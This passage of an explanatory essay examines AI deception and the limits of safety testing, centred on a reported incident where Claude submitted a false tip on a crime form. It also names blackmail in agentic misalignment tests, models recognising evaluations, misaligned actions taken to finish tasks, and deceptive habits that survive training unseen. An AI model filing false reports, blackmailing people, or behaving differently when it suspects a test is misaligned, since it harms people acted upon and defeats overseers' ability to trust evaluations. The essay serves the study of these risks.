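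The tip may not have been a lie in the strict sense. Claude hadn't seen anyone near the crime, so it probably had enough information to know the statement was false, but it may not have intended anyone to believe it. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", though it says this view may change. Similarly, someone who types nonsense into a form to test it isn't lying if they don't expect anyone to believe it.

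Anthropic has an obvious interest in the innocent explanation, but it fits the odd task Anthropic gave the model. Anthropic could test it by running many copies of Claude on harmless imitations of the page, some of which say that a detective will act on every tip. If Claude understood the consequences and still submitted the tip, it would be less convincing that Claude meant the tip as example content. Many AI studies would count the tip as a lie without running such a test.

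Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms when it shouldn't have, and says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training to reduce such behaviour. An optimist can reasonably say that early warning worked as it should, because a weak model did something wrong, the harm was small, and the developer found out and responded. A pessimist can reply that the warning went unread for ten weeks, and that Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it if other incidents hadn't already led it to review old transcripts.

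### What happens after a warning

Catching a deceptive model helps only if the response makes later models more honest. Suppose a model has 100 deceptive habits, and testers can detect 80 of them. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the testers will see a 90% improvement. But 28 habits remain, and the testers can't detect 20 of them.

The model could also learn to recognize tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests and got perfect scores on its evaluations of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. However, according to a passage from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5 often said in one set of extreme scenarios that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results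 to show what it would do in a real situation.

The later false tip is an example of a model doing well on tests for one kind of misconduct and still doing something those tests didn't cover. It doesn't prove that the perfect scores were wrong, because filling in a form carelessly is very different from blackmail.

Optimists can answer that today's models aren't good enough at deception to hide how they behave overall. Anthropic made this judgement in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks, but didn't believe it was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. Developers have found many failures, which supports this view, since a model that could reliably hide its misconduct would presumably have hidden more of them.

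Pessimists can answer that the failures developers find are the ones that models didn't hide well enough. Developers would see the same reassuring evidence if a model were hiding a few important things and being careless about the rest. This evidence also becomes less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

The optimists' best reply is that training could make the model more honest in general, rather than removing each deceptive habit separately. It could then also remove 18 of the 20 habits that testers can't detect, leaving ten in total instead of 28. This is plausible because GPT-4 learned to correctly answer questions that its weak teacher got wrong. But GPT-4 had no apparent reason to resist what its teacher was trying to teach, while a deceptive model might resist it.
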